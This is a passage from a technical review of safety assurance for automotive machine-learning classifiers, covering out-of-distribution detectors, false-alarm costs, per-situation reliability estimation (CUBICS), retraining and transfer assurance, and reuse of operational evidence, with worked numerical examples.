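Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike those the classifier was built on. Many detectors measure a distance from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, takes into account how features vary together. For two features, u and v, each measured in standard deviations from its mean, and with correlation ρ between them, it is the square root of

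D² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Suppose u is speed, v is loudness and their correlation ρ is 0.9, because faster cars are louder. A sound two standard deviations louder than average, at a speed two standard deviations above average, has a distance of 2.1. A sound that much quieter than average at the same speed has a distance of 8.9. Neither the speed nor the loudness is remarkable alone, but the combination almost never occurs in the training data.

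Other detectors reconstruct the input with an autoencoder and flag it if the reconstruction is poor, or use the classifier's confidence. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are built into the classifier, from wrappers, which are separate detectors placed around it. A wrapper needs more computing than a filter but is more independent, because a filter's performance depends on the classifier's. They also found that very few papers report how long their detectors take to run.

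Their review finds a role for these methods at every stage of a safety case. When specifying the system, engineers can set a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. They can use detection on the training data to find gaps and wrong labels, and use it during verification to find regions where the classifier is weak. After release, an alarm can switch the car to a safe fallback, and if alarms show a lasting rise, the team can retrain the classifier and the detector and revise the safety case.

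Hodge and colleagues also criticise researchers who equate "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". Their example is a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar, but its colour is irrelevant to the task, so the robot should carry on as normal. Familiar inputs can also be unsafe. A detector that compares inputs with the training data will accept a road sign that the classifier saw in training but never learned. It will also raise no alarm if a new tyre on a wet road sounds like the old tyre on a dry road, which is the worst case for the tyre-noise classifier.

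### What false alarms cost

A hypothetical classifier processes 100,000 one-second windows, about 28 hours of driving. It misclassifies 20 of the 100 unfamiliar windows and 100 of the 99,900 familiar ones. The table compares two settings of a detector, assuming that its alarms are unrelated to the classifier's errors within each group.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar windows flagged | 95% | 60% |
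| Familiar windows flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| Total alarms | 1,094 | 160 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 9% | 38% |
| Classifier errors caught, out of 120 | 20 | 12 |

Even the sensitive setting misses 100 of the 120 errors, because most errors occur on familiar inputs. The detector does catch 95 percent of unfamiliar windows, but a safety case that credited it with catching 95 percent of errors would be badly wrong.

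If each alarm makes the software output "not dry" for 30 seconds, and alarms occur at random, the sensitive setting disables the classifier for about 28 percent of the time and the strict one for about 5 percent. The driver loses some benefit but no safety, because "not dry" is the harmless answer. In SMIRK, by contrast, the car ignores an object that the monitor rejects, so a false alarm can make it miss a pedestrian. The effect of a false alarm therefore depends on the fallback, and the detector's limit has to be based on an analysis of the whole car.

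### CUBICS: separate estimates for each situation

Once the team has reliable results from the field, it can use them to update its estimate of the failure rate. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose doing this separately for each situation, because a single average can hide a weakness in fog or at night. Their method has four steps:

1. Engineers divide the operational design domain into situations, for example every combination of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night.
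2. For each situation, they record an "opinion" about whether the component behaves safely. With r successes and s failures, belief is r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief is s ÷ (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).
3. During use, the software estimates which situation the car is in and divides each new result accordingly. If it is 80 percent sure of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.
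4. It combines the opinions into one overall figure, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

The expected success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, usually half. With no data, the belief is 0 and the uncertainty is 1, so the method gives an expected success rate of 50 percent.

Herd and colleagues ran a simulation of 5,000 cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, starting with no prior evidence. The estimates approached the true rates, and those for rare situations stayed less certain, as they should. However, the simulation always gave the software the current situation, so it didn't test the division of results in step 3, the part a real car would need most.

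They then used recorded street images to test an object detector. It found 65.3 percent of all people, and 65.0 percent on clear days, but only 58.1 percent on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22 people, for which the method gives an expected rate of 25 percent. Herd and colleagues treat this result mainly as a reason to collect more data. But if the 22 cases are independent, the 95 percent interval is about 10 to 44 percent, which is already enough to conclude that the detector does worse in such fog.

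The starting assumption matters when data are scarce. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic raised the estimate for fog from 21.7 to 28.3 percent, but hardly affected the estimate for clear days.

Mistakes about the situation can do more damage. If the software wrongly files 1 percent of the clear-day results under fog at dawn or dusk, the method's formulas raise the estimate for fog from 25 to 51 percent and lower its uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. Herd and colleagues report that uncertainty rises when they mix in wrong results, but adding results can only lower it under these formulas. A safety case that uses the method needs separate evidence that the car recognises fog correctly.

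The method also never discounts old results, as they acknowledge. If a classifier fails in 1 percent of 10,000 cases and its failure rate then rises to 10 percent, the estimate after another 1,000 cases is still only 1.8 percent. The number of situations also grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors with three values each give 59,049 situations, most of which would have few results or none. The method is useful for a new car model because adding the model as a factor creates a set of situations with no results, which a reviewer can see at once.

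### An update that punishes violations

Herd and Heinemann's method uses the same kind of opinion, but reacts faster to evidence against the claim. They tested it in a simulator on a detector that locates traffic cones at construction sites. Before release, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7 percent. They turned these counts into an opinion about the claim that the detector performs well enough, and added some uncertainty because the test data might be flawed.

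During the simulated drive, the monitor examines ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. With three violations in ten frames, the formulas above give a belief of 7 ÷ 12 = 0.58 and a disbelief of 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25. The software merges this opinion with the existing one, which reduces uncertainty. It then moves some belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations, so that a violation has an immediate effect.

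In one simulated scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because other cones hid them. Confidence in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. Confidence rose gradually in a stretch without violations, and some uncertainty remained after a short night drive. The paper presents these results mainly as curves, and doesn't compare the method with alternatives or measure how often the method would raise false alarms.

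Two details of the published procedure would need to change before anyone used it in a safety case. A frame without cones counts as a success, so driving along an empty road raises the calculated confidence that the detector can find cones. The threshold is also far looser than the evidence behind the claim. A detector that found only 60 percent of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, and confidence in it would keep rising. Counting only frames that contain cones and setting the threshold from the safety requirement would fix both problems.

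Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from the usual rules for updating probabilities, so the result isn't a probability of failure. It is better suited to deciding when to investigate than to showing that a classifier meets its acceptance criterion. They suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, to avoid switching a function on and off repeatedly. The simulator supplied the positions of the cones, so a monitor in a real car would need another source for them.

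### Planned changes and transfer assurance

When a manufacturer retrains a classifier, current practice would require a complete new assessment. Picardi and colleagues propose a process called transfer assurance to avoid repeating everything:

1. Initial development: the team builds the classifier and its safety case with AMLAS, and derives monitors from the safety case.
2. Change analysis: a monitor's alarm or a developer's request starts a review. People assess which parts of the safety case the change affects, write down their reasons, and choose a response.
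3. Redevelopment: if the classifier needs retraining, the team retrains as little of it as possible, repeats only the affected parts of AMLAS, and updates the monitors.

Picardi and colleagues present this as a concept, illustrated with examples, and leave its application to real driving and healthcare systems for later work. They also say they don't yet have a strategy for assuring a partly retrained model.

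Software can help with the second stage. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, built a prototype for factory vehicles that attaches searchable tags to each item of evidence. For example, one argument is that an unnecessary stop is harmless because any vehicle behind keeps a safe braking distance. This argument is tagged "braking distance", so an engineer planning to move the vehicle to a factory with faster traffic can search for it. Where possible, the prototype recalculates whether the evidence still holds. It only finds evidence that somebody has tagged correctly, and Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some tests in case the argument has gaps.

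Suppose the manufacturer of variant V wants to approve a new, quieter tyre. The table shows what happens to the evidence if the classifier stays the same, and if the team retrains it with recordings of the new tyre.

| Evidence | Same classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old recordings with wet or dry labels | Carry over | Carry over |
| List of tyre properties | Add the new tyre | Add the new tyre |
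| 299 wet stretches on the old tyres | Carry over for those tyres | Repeat |
| Wet stretches on the new tyre | New tests | New tests |
| Comparison with the production software | Carries over | Repeat |
| Tests of the checks on speed, temperature and variant code | Carry over | Carry over if that code is unchanged |
| Analysis of how many errors the controls can tolerate | Recheck with the new tyre's grip | Recheck with the new tyre's grip |
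| Alarm thresholds of the monitors | Recheck | Set again |

The team should first test the existing classifier on the new tyre, because a pass would save most of the work in the last column. If the classifier fails, retraining it also affects its results on the old tyres. The classifier Porsche and Fraunhofer described has a single prototype for dry roads, and moving that prototype to suit a quiet tyre changes its distance to every other sound. Freezing most of a neural network during retraining wouldn't avoid this problem, because changing only the last layer can still change the output for any input.

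The old recordings can serve as a regression test, which checks that an update hasn't made anything worse. Like the table, *The missing link* (2021) treats test data for a perception component as still valid after the component changes, but requires the team to recheck the performance limits. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) expects a regression test to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. Equal scores aren't enough to show this. If both versions fail on 5 of 1,000 wet recordings, but the new version's failures all occur on concrete at high speed, the update has created a new weakness.

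The team must also test the new classifier together with its monitor. Suppose the old version makes 100 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 90. The new version makes 40, and the monitor catches 20 of them. The classifier has improved, but the number of errors that reach the controls has doubled from 10 to 20.

Restricting use can be better than retraining. If the car can identify the new tyre, for instance from a chip inside it, the software can output "not dry" whenever that tyre is fitted. Owners of the tyre lose the benefit, but the evidence for cars with other tyres stays valid. If the car can't identify the tyre, the manufacturer would have to either withhold approval of it or limit how far the controls act on a "dry" output in all cars. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have no guidance yet for choosing between new data, new labels and a narrower claim.

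### How far a predecessor's record helps

A manufacturer with years of good results from older cars will want to count them as evidence for a new variant. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers have long done this for mechanical systems, but that software adds difficulties. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* how much an old record counts as evidence when the same vehicle moves to new conditions, in this case from winter to summer.

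The claim is that the vehicle fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Their assessor is 80 percent confident, for each season, that it fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter. The method looks for the lowest confidence in the claim compatible with these beliefs. They report that, after 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this minimum from 84.4 to 89.9 percent. Overall, they estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

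The published percentages seem too high. An assessor could put 80 percent on a summer failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and 20 percent on one just above 1 in 1,000, which fits all the stated beliefs. After the 200 summer scenarios alone, this assessor would be 82.7 percent confident, which is below the published minimum. With the winter record included, some permitted beliefs give only 84.7 percent. The main conclusion still holds. An old record helps a little and then stops helping, because even a very long winter record can't remove the 10 percent chance that summer is worse.

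That 10 percent therefore deserves most of the scrutiny. The researchers support it by assuming that difficult scenarios make up 14 percent of driving in winter and 9 percent in summer. But if each difficult summer scenario were twice as likely to cause a failure as a winter one, the failure rate from such scenarios would be higher in summer (9 × 2 = 18, against 14 × 1 = 14). Claiming that variant V is "no worse than the old car" would require evidence about its wheel housing, tyres and microphones. For a camera system, a small distance between the old and new camera layouts wouldn't be enough evidence, because that distance doesn't account for the windscreen and much else.

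Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also keep the vehicle and its software fixed, and leave changes to them for future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this kind of calculation to new software versions as well as new environments. The mathematics is similar, but a retrained classifier can fail on inputs its predecessor handled well, so only tests of the new version can justify confidence that it is no worse.

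Even without this assumption, the old record shows which conditions caused trouble before, so the team can test those first on V. It can also support a gradual release. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose extending a new system's use in steps, each justified by the safe operation so far. Suppose a small fleet of V completes 3,000 independent wet stretches without a false "dry". The team can then be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, another 3,000 stretches would produce about three dangerous errors, while a release to customers who drive 300,000 would produce about 300. With smaller steps, the monitors may reveal a problem while few cars have it, provided the early fleet experiences the same tyres, weather and wear as later customers' cars.
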